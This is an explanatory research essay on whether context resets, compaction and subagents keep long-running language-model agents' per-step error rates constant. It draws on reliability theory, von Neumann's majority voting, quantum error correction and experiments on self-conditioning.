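# Do context resets, compaction and subagents restore a constant error rate in long-running AI agents?

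## Why errors per step can rise, and what a reset is meant to undo

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by calling a language model repeatedly. In each call, the program sends the model a text, called the context, and the model returns a request for an action, such as opening a file, running a test or searching the web. The program then carries out the action and adds the result to the context. One action together with its result is a step. The context is the model's only source of information about the task apart from its training.

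Long tasks fill the context, which holds a limited amount of text, and many models lose accuracy well before they reach that limit. Developers therefore shorten the history, restart the model from notes, or hand parts of the work to other instances of the model. These techniques keep a long task within the limit, and their users often hope that they will also make an agent no more likely to make an error at step 500 than at step 5.

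### The simplest model

Suppose every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and one wrong step ruins the task. Then n steps succeed with probability p^n, so the longest task the agent can manage at a required success rate s is n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At s = 0.5, this length is the agent's 50% horizon, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999.

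*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula from two assumptions. The first is that the accuracy of a step is constant over the task and independent of earlier steps. The second is that the model never corrects a mistake, which is untrue of real agents whenever they repair a failing test. This section is about the first assumption.

An error rate is stationary if it does not change as the task goes on. The p^n model assumes a stationary rate. If that rate is 1% per step, the agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. So a higher failure rate on longer tasks is not by itself evidence that the agent makes more errors per step as a task goes on.

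An error rate can be stationary but still above the baseline, which is the rate for the same kind of step in a fresh context with correct inputs. If an agent's error rate starts at a baseline of 1%, climbs to 3% and stays there, it is stationary from then on, but the agent has only a 22% chance of getting through the next fifty steps without an error, compared with 61% for a fresh agent.

Much of the public debate about whether agents get worse during a task has relied on success curves for whole tasks. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, plots agents' success against the time a human needs for each task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. The hazard is the chance of a first failure at a given point,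 provided that none has happened yet. If it is constant, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data and found a declining hazard for every model. Taken at face value, this contradicts the worry that agents deteriorate.

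The hazard on the pooled curve can fall even when the hazard within each task is constant. If half of all tasks carried a constant 1% risk of failure per step and the other half a constant 10%, the pooled hazard would be 5.5% at the first step and about 1% after fifty, because by then the agent would have failed nearly all of the hard tasks. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote to the first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, builds on it to prove that curves of the two kinds METR and Hamilton fitted can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely one measures them.

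Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. The more often two runs of one task agree, the more of the curve's gentle slope must come from differences between tasks, and the steeper each task's own curve must be. On METR's data, Zhao finds no model with a clearly declining hazard, and for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the estimates point to a rising one. That result depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in the newer release it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that humans were actually timed on. Nobody observed the same task at several lengths, so the rise may only mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time humans take to do them.

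Finding out whether the error rate rises requires scoring individual steps. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task in which the model looks up a number in a list on each turn and adds it to a running total. The strongest model in their main test, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86%. Accuracy on single turns also fell, even though the scoring did not penalize a wrong total carried over from the previous turn, so the error rate per step did rise in this task.

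### Two proposed causes

Long-context degradation is a loss of accuracy as the context grows, even when everything in it is correct. Anthropic's engineering blog describes the decline as gradual and attributes it partly to training, which gives models less practice with connections across very long texts. The size of the loss varies widely. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points when the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while one model lost nothing. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), adding irrelevant text hurt accuracy badly on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, but did little harm on SQuAD, where one passage holds the answer.

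Researchers disagree about whether length itself reduces accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) argues that it does. On a task of summing variables, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%, though its score for retrieving the relevant text dropped by only 8%. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) asked small models for a code number buried in other text. Neutral filler barely reduced accuracy for most of them, up to 32,000 tokens on one model. But that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and beyond when the filler had the same format as the answer and some of it gave the same item a different number. Liu attributes this to the model dividing a fixed amount of attention over its context, so that near-copies of the right statement draw attention away from it.

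Liu tested models of at most 3 billion parameters on one artificial task, and accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. But the finding should concern people who run coding agents. An agent that edits a file ten times has ten versions of it in its history, nine of them out of date. These are the kind of competing statements that hurt performance in Liu's tests. If the result carries over to coding agents, removing stale versions matters more than shortening the history.

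Self-conditioning is the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues, who proposed the term, suspect that it happens because training rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. When they planted errors in the context, they found the effect in models that answer directly but not in the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering.

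Long-context degradation can raise the hazard, the chance of a first error at a given step, because it occurs even when the history contains no errors. Self-conditioning requires an earlier error, so it can raise only the per-step error rate, the share of attempts at a given step that go wrong. It therefore makes no difference when a single error ruins the task. It matters in most agent work, where a task can survive small errors but not a run of them.

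Wrong inputs are a separate problem. If a running total is off by ten at turn 20 and the model adds correctly from then on, the answer will still be off by ten, even though the per-step error rate after turn 20 is zero.

### What each technique discards and keeps

Suppose a user asks an agent to stop a web shop from charging sales tax on shipping, and to leave the refund code alone. The agent opens `tax.py`, which stores tax rates as fractions (0.2), and mistakes them for percentages. It notes in its reasoning that they are percentages and edits `invoice.py` to divide every rate by 100. Forty steps later, file listings and test output have almost filled the context, and the checkout page still needs the same change.

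With a sliding window, the program keeps the most recent messages and drops older ones. This removes the misreading of `tax.py` from the context, but it also removes the instruction about refunds unless the developer has pinned the user's first message.

Clearing old tool outputs is more selective. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for users of Anthropic's programming interface, describes how a short placeholder replaces older results once the context passes a threshold (100,000 tokens by default), while the record of each call and everything the agent wrote stay. The guide lists this among the safest methods because the agent can always open a file again. In the tax example, though, the text of `tax.py` disappears while the agent's wrong remark about it remains. The agent could then discover the error only by rereading the file.

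Compaction replaces some or all of the history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes algorithms that select existing items from algorithms that write new text. A written summary of the tax job might record that shipping tax was removed in `invoice.py`, that rates are percentages, and that the checkout page still has to be done. It might omit the warning about refunds. Deployed agents build each summary on the previous one. They usually keep the full record in storage but no longer work from it, because doing so would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing a history of 800,000 tokens afresh into 100,000 would take about 26 minutes and $13 for a single query, at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

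A context reset starts a new context that contains only the task and a handoff note or files. Compaction continues the old conversation in shortened form, sometimes with the latest messages intact. The two differ only in the text the model receives, because a model has no memory outside its context. Anthropic reports, in a post on long-running applications, that compaction alone was not enough for strong performance on long tasks with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that resets did better. In the web shop example, a reset restores the user's original request, including the refund warning. The new context also includes whatever the first agent wrote in the note, and if that agent treated the rates as percentages, it probably wrote that down.

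A subagent is a separate instance of the model that does part of the task in its own context and returns a report. The main agent could have sent one to find every place where the shop's code reads a tax rate. The subagent would open thirty files and send back a paragraph, so the files would never enter the main context. But if the main agent's brief wrongly described the rates as percentages, the subagent would be misled from its first step. And if the subagent's report was wrong, the main agent wouldn't have the files that would contradict it.

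External memory consists of files, databases or logs outside the context that the agent can read and write. It doesn't remove anything from the context by itself, so developers combine it with one of the other techniques. For example, the agent keeps a progress file, then reads it after a reset and continues. External memory is recommended for knowledge that has to last from one session to the next, but errors saved there, such as a wrong tax rate, last just as long.

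### Where an error can sit

By step 40, the mistake about tax rates is in the context, as a remark in the transcript, and in the environment, as a faulty line in `invoice.py`. It may also be in a summary, a handoff note or a progress file. In the wide sense, carried state is everything that survives a reset, including the faulty line. But the environment should be treated separately, because correcting the notes does not correct the code.

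A reset clears only the context. According to the documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user who goes back to an earlier point can restore the conversation, the code or both, and summarizing the conversation changes no files. Anthropic also notes that the tool that lets a program restore files leaves the conversation intact, so an agent can have repaired code and a transcript that still contains the reasoning that broke it. Even restoring both leaves some changes in place, because the snapshots omit changes made through shell commands and most edits by subagents. For subagents' edits, Anthropic directs users to the version-control program Git.

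A reset can plausibly undo the part of the rise that comes from the context: its length, its stale and competing statements, and the visible record of past errors. Even then, it may succeed only partly, because the error rate can climb again between resets. For example, if an agent's error rate climbs from 1% to 3% over fifty steps and each reset returns it to 1%, the rate averages about 2% over a long task. That average no longer rises, but it is twice the baseline, and the agent has about a 13% chance of getting through a hundred steps without an error, compared with 37% at a constant 1%. If each handoff note also adds a few wrong statements to those it inherited, the error rate after each reset starts slightly higher than after the one before, so the average rises over the task too.

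Judging these techniques therefore requires evidence on three questions. Does the per-step error rate stop rising over many resets? Does it return to the baseline when measured on the same kind of step with correct inputs? Without that control, a harder late stage of the task could be mistaken for a decline in the agent. Which errors carry over in the notes and files, where the next step will build on them even if it makes no new errors?

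## The theory: how refresh steps work and what a reset leaves out

A reset gives the model a short, clean context, but the agent must then rely on the carried state for everything it has learned so far, and that state may be incomplete or wrong. Two small mathematical models show when a reset does more good than harm and whether errors level off in the long run. Their numbers are illustrative and weren't measured on any agent.

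### When a reset pays

Let a be the number of steps since the last reset, and let the hazard, the chance of an error on the next step, be h(a) = 0.002 + 0.0001a. The hazard is 0.2% in a fresh context and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each step, reaching 1.2% after 100 steps. Suppose that any error ruins the task.

The chance of getting through a run of steps is the product of 1 − h(a) over those steps. For small hazards this is close to e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards. Over 200 steps without a reset, the constant part of the hazard adds 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 to H, and the rising part adds 0.0001 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 1.99. H is then 2.39, and the agent finishes about 9% of its tasks. If it resets every 20 steps, the rising part starts from zero each time and adds 0.019 per stretch, or 0.19 over ten stretches. H drops to 0.59, and the agent finishes 55% of its tasks.

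If the hazard stayed constant at its baseline of 0.2%, the agent would finish 67% of its tasks. Even with these perfect resets, its completion rate is 12 percentage points lower, because the hazard still climbs within each stretch of 20 steps.

Real resets lose information. Let c be the probability that a reset damages the carried state badly enough to ruin the task, for example because the handoff note omits the instruction to leave the refund code alone. Resetting every 20 steps means nine resets in a 200-step task, and the probability that none of them ruins it is (1 − c)^9. If c is 5%, this probability is 63%, which cuts the success rate from 55% to 35%, still far above the 9% without resets. Resetting every 20 steps stops helping when c reaches about 18%, because (1 − c)^9 has then fallen to the ratio of 9% to 55%.

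With lossy resets, the agent can also reset too often:

| Steps between resets | Resets in 200 steps | Success if resets lose nothing | Success if each reset has a 5% chance of ruining the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 50 | 3 | 41% | 35% |
| 40 | 4 | 45% | 37% |
| 20 | 9 | 55% | 35% |
| 10 | 19 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 199 | 67% | below 0.01% |

If the hazard rises by b per step and the agent resets every L steps, the rise adds about bL²/2 to H between resets, or bL/2 per step. The loss at each reset adds about c, or c/L per step. The sum bL/2 + c/L is smallest when its two terms are equal, so the best interval is L = √(2c/b). With c = 0.05 and b = 0.0001, that is about 32 steps. Any interval between 25 and 40 steps gives a success rate of about 37%, so the exact choice within that range matters little.

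At the best interval, the agent's average risk per step stays at about 0.002 + √(2bc), or 0.5%, however long the task lasts. This is roughly two and a half times the baseline.

This calculation assumes that the loss from a reset is the same whether the note covers ten steps or a hundred. If the loss were instead proportional to the number of steps covered, say 0.25% per step, frequent resets would lose no more in total than rare ones, and the agent should reset as often as it can. Repeated compaction probably causes both fixed and proportional losses. A longer stretch gives the model more to leave out, but each new summary also rewrites the old one and can drop facts that earlier summaries kept.

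Reliability engineers, who study how machines age and fail, call a repair a renewal if it makes a machine as good as new and imperfect if it achieves less. Software rejuvenation, the practice of restarting a program on schedule before leaked memory and other leftovers make it fail, most closely resembles a context reset. But unlike a restarted web server, which typically reads settings that someone wrote before the trouble began, a restarted agent reads a note that its predecessor wrote at the end of a stretch, when the hazard was highest.

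### Corruption and repair

In most agent work, not every error is fatal. An agent whose notes wrongly describe tax rates as percentages may reopen `tax.py` and notice the mistake. So suppose the state carried across resets is either good or corrupted, and each reset corrupts a good state with probability c and repairs a corrupted one with probability r.

Suppose a reset repairs a corrupted state with probability r and corrupts a clean one with probability c. If the state is corrupted with probability x before a reset, it is corrupted with probability x(1 − r) + (1 − x)c afterwards. This probability stops changing when repairs balance new corruption, so xr = (1 − x)c and the long-run probability is c/(c + r). Each reset multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − c − r.

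With c = 5% again and resets that never repair anything, 40% of runs have a corrupted state after ten resets and 64% after twenty, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. If each reset has a 50% chance of repairing a corrupted state, the share reaches 8% after three resets and settles near 9%. Without repair, a long-running agent's errors therefore keep growing even if each reset is fairly reliable.

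Suppose that a step goes wrong 1% of the time when the carried state is good and 20% of the time when it is corrupted. If the state is corrupted at 9% of steps, the average error rate is 2.7%, which no longer rises but is nearly three times the baseline. An experimenter who tests this agent only on steps with correct inputs would measure 1% and conclude that resets fully restore the baseline. That is right for those steps, but a user would care more about the 2.7% because it also counts the steps with corrupted state.

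The formula also indicates that developers would do best to focus on reducing c. Even perfect repair (r = 1) leaves a corrupted share of 4.8% when c is 5%, because each reset can corrupt the state again. To reduce the share to 1% with r = 0.5, developers would have to cut c to about 0.5%.

Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a fraction of the same form for a bit that passes repeatedly through a noisy gate that flips 0s with one probability and 1s with another. Sun also points out that preserving a distribution is different from preserving information. After many passes, the share of ones is stable, but the bit holds almost no information about its original value. Similarly, a steady error rate doesn't prove that an agent's notes still contain the user's original request.

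Sun's essay starts from the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. If Y depends on X, and Z is computed from Y alone, then Z can't contain more information about X than Y does. Here X is the true state of the web shop, Y is the handoff note, and Z is the next agent's beliefs. If the note doesn't indicate how `tax.py` stores its rates, the next agent can't work that out from the note alone. There are also formal limits on how much a summary of a given size can keep. To fill gaps in the note, the agent needs information from outside it, such as the file itself, the user's original request, or general knowledge, like the fact that a sales tax of 0.2% would be odd.

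Experiments are needed to find out how long a wrong value survives in an agent's notes. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers build repair into the machine, rather than leaving it to chance as happens with these notes.

### Majority votes among unreliable parts

John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*, deal with how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One of his examples is a memory cell that stores one bit by feeding its output back into its input. On each cycle, the cell flips the bit with probability ε. After s cycles, the chance that it holds the right bit is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^s/2. With ε = 1%, that chance is 68% after 50 cycles and 57% after 100, and it approaches 50% as the cycles continue. Von Neumann was more concerned that the output would eventually have nothing to do with the input than that it would be wrong.

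The cell is a case of the repair model in which c and r both equal ε, so the corrupted share tends to one half. A second flip undoes the first only by accident, because nothing in the cell distinguishes a flip that repairs from one that corrupts. Computer scientists still conclude, as Gács (1986) does at the start of a paper on reliable computation, that stored information decays, so a machine must actively maintain it.

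Von Neumann's remedy was to run several copies and take a vote. His basic part, the majority organ, takes three inputs and returns the value that at least two of them share. If each input is independently wrong with probability η, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 5% that is 0.725%, so a perfect voter reduces the error rate almost sevenfold. Voting requires no information about what the bit means, because disagreement among the copies is enough to detect an error and the majority determines which copy to overrule.

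The voter can also fail. If it errs with probability ε and each input is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). A voter with a 1% error rate still reduces a 5% input error rate to 1.7%. But a voter with a 5% error rate raises it to 5.65%, which is worse than no vote. Over a series of such votes, the error rate settles at 5.9%, above the 5% rate of a single part. If ε is 1/6 or more, there is no stable error rate below one half, and the error rate approaches one half over a long series of votes.

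*Probabilistic Logics* sets two conditions for this calculation. The errors on the three inputs must be independent, and the inputs must all agree when nothing has failed. If these conditions don't hold, the best general bound on the output error is ε + 3η, which is larger than η, so the bound grows at every stage of a long computation.

A machine built this way still can't be more reliable than its last part, because a single voter produces the final output. To get round this, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that are all meant to carry the same bit. A bundle counts as a 1 if nearly all its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if hardly any do. A few faulty wires then do no harm, as long as their number doesn't grow.

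The restoring organ keeps the share of faulty wires from growing. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), this small circuit in each bundle reduces a share below 5ε to less than 2ε. If two bundles, each with a faulty share below 2ε, pass through gates that fail with probability ε, at most 2ε + 2ε + ε = 5ε of the resulting wires are faulty. A round of majority votes then leaves at most about ε + 3(5ε)² = ε + 75ε², which is below 2ε if ε is below 1/75, or about 1.3%. The machine can repeat this cycle of computing and restoring for a very long time.

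The votes help only if the three wires that meet at a gate have independent faults, so von Neumann shuffled the wires at random before each vote. *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements* (2016) describes how the outputs of one round of majority gates are randomly rearranged again before the next round.

*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) later assigned separate error thresholds to the two halves of the cycle, one for the gates that remove noise and one for the gates that compute. The tolerable error rate also depends on the number of inputs. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, studies networks of simple threshold units and shows that making many copies of every unit is enough to protect against random flips if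 the flip probability is below 1/(2ek), where e is about 2.718 and k is the largest number of inputs that any unit reads. The bound is about 6% for three inputs and 0.18% for a hundred. An agent's step isn't a threshold unit, but a step that must combine many facts from its notes plausibly also needs each fact to be more reliable.

### The threshold theorem

The most developed theory of refresh steps comes from quantum computing. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, develops errors even while idle. An error-correcting code spreads one logical qubit's information over a block of several physical qubits. The machine regularly measures whether the qubits in a block are consistent with each other, without revealing the data, and uses the results to correct the block.

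*Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why errors can build up even if a quantum computer corrects its blocks of qubits after every operation. First, a gate that connects two qubits can spread an error from one to the other. Second, the parts that carry out the correction are themselves noisy, so they can put new errors into the data.

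A correction step, or gadget, therefore has to satisfy two conditions. For a code that can repair one error per block, Spencer and colleagues state them as follows:

- If one fault occurs during the correction, the block comes out with at most one error.
- If the block goes in with at most one error and the correction runs without a fault, the block comes out with the right logical content.

The first condition generalizes to the recovery property, which requires the output to be close to some valid state of the code. The second generalizes to the correctness property, which requires the output to encode the same data as the input. A gadget needs both, because a valid block can still encode the wrong value.

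To limit the spread of errors, engineers design gates so that a fault in one block can reach other blocks but can't multiply within a block. They also guard against faults in the correction itself. One scheme, due to Peter Shor, prepares a group of helper qubits and tests them before they touch the data, discarding the group if it fails. It then repeats each measurement and takes a majority vote, because a single reading may be wrong.

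According to the threshold theorem, a noisy machine that takes these precautions can carry out a computation of any length with high accuracy if the error probability of every part is below a fixed threshold. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, explains the idea with a code that repairs one error per block. If each part fails with probability p, a logical error requires at least two faults in the same block. Its probability is therefore at most Cp², where C depends on the number of ways two faults can cause a logical error. This number depends on the code and the gadgets, but not on the length of the computation. If p is below 1/C, then Cp² is smaller than p, so the code reduces the probability of error.

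Engineers can then treat the protected circuit as an ordinary circuit and protect it again. The error becomes C(Cp²)² = (Cp)³p, and after k rounds it is at most (Cp)^(2^k − 1) × p. With C = 100, the threshold is 1%. Parts that fail once in a thousand operations give logical error rates of at most one in ten thousand after one round, one in a million after two and one in ten billion after three. For parts that fail 2% of the time, which is above the threshold, each round raises the bound, first to 4% and then to 16%.

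Quantum error correction adds moderate overhead in theory, with a circuit of N operations growing to about N times a power of log N, but the overhead is high in practice. Spencer and colleagues put the error threshold of the surface code, a leading design, at between 0.1% and 1%, and estimate that protecting one logical qubit can take 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits.

The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that faults are independent. Spencer and colleagues describe a weaker condition that is also enough. For any given set of m places in the circuit, the chance that all of them fail must be at most p^m. This allows some correlation, but large groups of simultaneous faults must be extremely rare.

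### What a plain summary supplies

Together, von Neumann's construction and the threshold theorem set four requirements for a refresh step. It needs fresh working parts and redundant copies whose disagreement reveals an error. Its corrections must remove errors faster than they add new ones, and its faults must be sufficiently independent. A plain summary provides fresh parts but does not easily meet the other three requirements.

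Errors in a quantum computer produce entropy, and Watrous describes error correction as constant work to remove it. The correction steps need fresh helper qubits because they move traces of the errors onto these qubits, which the machine then measures. Similarly, starting a new context removes the parts of an agent's history that can raise its error rate.

The resemblance does not extend to redundancy, because a summary is a single text based on a single reading. In the tax example, the full history held both the text of `tax.py` and the agent's mistaken remark about it, so a careful reader could have noticed the conflict. A summary that keeps only the remark preserves the error without the file text that could reveal it.

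Quantum engineers avoid decoding a logical qubit, operating on it and encoding it again. Watrous explains that this would be simpler, but an error could occur while the data is unprotected. An agent takes a comparable risk when it compacts its history. The summary becomes the only account it works from, and nothing protects against a wording error at the point where it would do the most damage.

Whether a summary removes more errors than it adds depends on the model that writes it. This is usually the same model that made the errors, and it works from the longest context the agent has had since the last reset, so it resembles the voter with the same error rate as its inputs. Models are good at writing coherent notes, so a summary will often satisfy something like the recovery property and read as a valid description of a project. The correctness property would require it to describe the actual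 project. There is a real risk of mistaking a coherent summary for a corrected one, because a note with the wrong tax rates can read just as well as one with the right rates.

A summary can spread errors too. The agent reads it at every later step, so one false line about tax rates can lead to a faulty edit in each file that handles money. Circuit designers would forbid a connection that lets one error spread this way.

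Taking a majority vote among three summaries would add redundancy, and some agent systems vote on every step, but three instances of one model that read the same history can fail for the same reasons. Suppose that each summary gets a fact wrong 5% of the time, and that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a misleading line in the history that causes all three to err together. A majority vote then reduces the error rate to about 2.3%, compared with 0.725% if the faults were independent. More summaries would bring the rate closer to 2% but never below it. The condition that Spencer and colleagues describe is far from met here. If p is 5%, it requires three given faults to coincide at most about once in 8,000 cases, but the misleading line produces all three in one case out of 50.

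Resets can still help. The threshold theorem concerns computations of any length, whereas an agent may only need to complete 200 steps. In the first model, imperfect resets without repair raised success from 9% to 35%. But according to the theory, a fresh context does not imply a constant error rate. An agent that works for thousands of steps also needs repair.

### Tests, files and logs as further copies

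Besides its summary, an agent usually still has access to code, test results, the user's messages and logs of earlier tool calls, which contain information about the task that hasn't passed through the summary. Unlike gates, an agent can also interpret what it reads, so it can notice that a tax rate of 0.2% is implausible even without a second copy of the rate. On this view, the environment supplies the redundancy, and a reset works as a refresh step if the agent consults the environment each time.

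*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how to calculate the value of such a check. Suppose that a check passes a share β of correct results and a share α of wrong ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that the result is correct by β/α. This is Bayes' rule, so it doesn't depend on anything new in the preprint. A check that passes correct and wrong results equally often leaves the odds unchanged. If a result passes several checks, each multiplies the odds by its own ratio, provided that the checks' errors are independent both among correct results and among wrong ones.

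If a handoff note is wrong 5% of the time, the odds that it is right are 19 to 1. Suppose the agent checks the note against the files and the user's request, and the check passes 95% of good notes and 10% of bad ones. For notes that pass, the odds rise to about 180 to 1, which means 0.55% of them are wrong. If the agent rewrites the notes that fail without causing new problems, success in the 200-step model rises from 35% to 53%, close to the 55% for perfect resets. In the repair model with r = 0.5, the corrupted share settles at about 1% instead of 9%.

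The gain nearly disappears if the model only rereads its own note. If it approves 95% of good notes and 85% of bad ones, 4.5% of the approved notes are still wrong. The gain therefore depends heavily on what the agent compares the note with. Aksu lists test suites among the checks the rule covers, and also proves that when voters share causes of error, there can be a minimum error rate that adding more votes can't reduce.

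Some of the records an agent can consult repeat its own mistakes. If the agent misreads `tax.py` and then writes a progress file, that file will contain the same error, so finding the claim in both the summary and the progress file should add nothing to anyone's confidence. The user's original message, raw tool output, files the agent hasn't changed and tests that people wrote before the job began are better evidence because they don't depend on the agent's interpretation.

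Even good evidence may only show that something is wrong, without showing what. In a vote among three wires, the disagreement that exposes a fault also identifies the faulty wire. But a failing test doesn't identify the faulty line, and a contradiction between a note and a file doesn't settle which is right. The agent has to decide, using the same model that made the error. It has a fair chance with the note and the file, since a file is normally better evidence than a note about it. But a note that gives the wrong unit may influence how the next agent reads the number, and then the second reading isn't independent of the first. Reading the file before the note would be safer.

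Checks take up context as well. If the agent rereads thirty files after every reset, it starts the next stretch with a long context and loses part of the reset's benefit. Tests use less context, because a whole suite can return only a few lines.

However, tests cover only what their writers thought of. A suite for the invoice code can pass even when the instruction about refunds is missing from the note. Many agents also write their own tests. If the agent in the web shop wrote its tests after misreading `tax.py`, they would check for a tax of 20 cents on a $100 order instead of $20, and the faulty code would pass.

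## Experiments that edit the model's history and measure the next step

A reset can lower an agent's error rate only to the extent that the agent's history causes errors. Researchers can measure this by editing the history and then asking the model for the same next step. If accuracy improves when past errors are removed, those errors were causing some of the new ones.

### The running-sum test

Sinha and colleagues designed a running-sum task in which the context contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between -99 and 99. On each turn, the user sends one word and the model replies with only the new total. The model doesn't need to plan, because the user's word determines what to look up, and it needs no outside knowledge, because the dictionary is in the context.

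To find out why accuracy per turn falls, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version had the same number of past turns, so any further loss of accuracy as the share of errors grows must come from the errors. A loss with a fully correct history suggests that length itself reduces accuracy.

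Both causes reduced accuracy. With an error-free history, the smaller models (4 to 32 billion parameters) were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. The loss shrank as the models got bigger, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed near perfect. But when they answered directly, even the largest models showed self-conditioning, becoming less accurate as the share of errors in the history grew.

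The large models' near-perfect scores don't rule out long-context degradation at the lengths agents reach. A hundred turns of this task probably take up only a few thousand tokens, whereas a coding agent may work with a hundred thousand. Sinha and colleagues also observed that models which handle 100 turns well lose accuracy when the task continues longer.

They then tested the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers, and at adding two numbers, when they didn't have to keep a running total. When the user supplied the numbers and the model only had to maintain the sum, accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when the model also had to look the numbers up. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping track of a changing state while doing something else. Writing the state down may help. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a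 follow-up on the same Qwen3 models that scores the parts of a step separately, reports that a counter the model wrote out explicitly stayed correct.

### Removing the history instead of correcting it

Outside an experiment, developers can't replace all of an agent's wrong answers with right ones, because they don't know which answers are wrong. They can only drop old text. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving Gemma3 12B a sliding window, and the model performed better and kept going longer with smaller windows.

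The paper attributes the gain to the model seeing fewer of its own errors. But a smaller window also shortens the context, so this test can't separate the two causes as the rewritten histories can. The experiment is evidence that a smaller window lowers the error rate, but it doesn't test whether the smallest window restores first-turn accuracy.

The researchers explain that the window works here because the task is Markovian, meaning that the next step depends only on the current state. The latest message contains the latest total, and the dictionary never changes, so dropping older turns loses nothing the model needs. They write that a fixed window suits only tasks without long-range dependencies. Even in this ideal case, the window does not correct errors, because it keeps the latest total whether or not that total is right.

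*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) proposes clearing an agent's context periodically, instead of sliding a window over it, to get the agent out of loops in which it repeats its earlier errors. Periodic clearing also takes less computation, because a window that moves on every turn prevents earlier computation from being reused. But the paper treats context length as a trade-off, since an agent with a short context tries new strategies more readily, while one with a long context can learn from what has already happened.

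It was less effective to keep the history and ask the model to check it. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total on every turn and recompute the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, then collapsed sooner than they did without the checks, which filled their context. Qwen3 models that reason at length gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers from Gemma3 12B also helped only slightly, perhaps because the answers were based on the same history and so shared many errors.

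Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that about 48% of failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20% on GAIA (questions for a general assistant) resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. The figures show that such loops are common among failures, but not that the history caused them, because nobody edited these histories and an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it still can't do the task.

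### Whether thinking removes the problem

Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, to train thinking models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in the Qwen3 thinking models. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Gemma3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step still got worse as the share of errors rose, but this result is harder to interpret because the researchers had to invent flawed reasoning for the earlier turns.

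They suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation of the text. Or the model may benefit because the program deletes its reasoning from earlier turns, so it thinks about each turn afresh. If the second explanation is right, part of the benefit credited to thinking comes from removing history, and these models already get a small reset on every turn.

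Thinking does not seem to always prevent self-conditioning, so a reset may still restore substantial accuracy in current models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found large accuracy losses in thinking models, including Qwen3. They gave 11 models difficult problems, either alone or with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to verify each solution before writing their own. The table shows the average accuracy of five of these models over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

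| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

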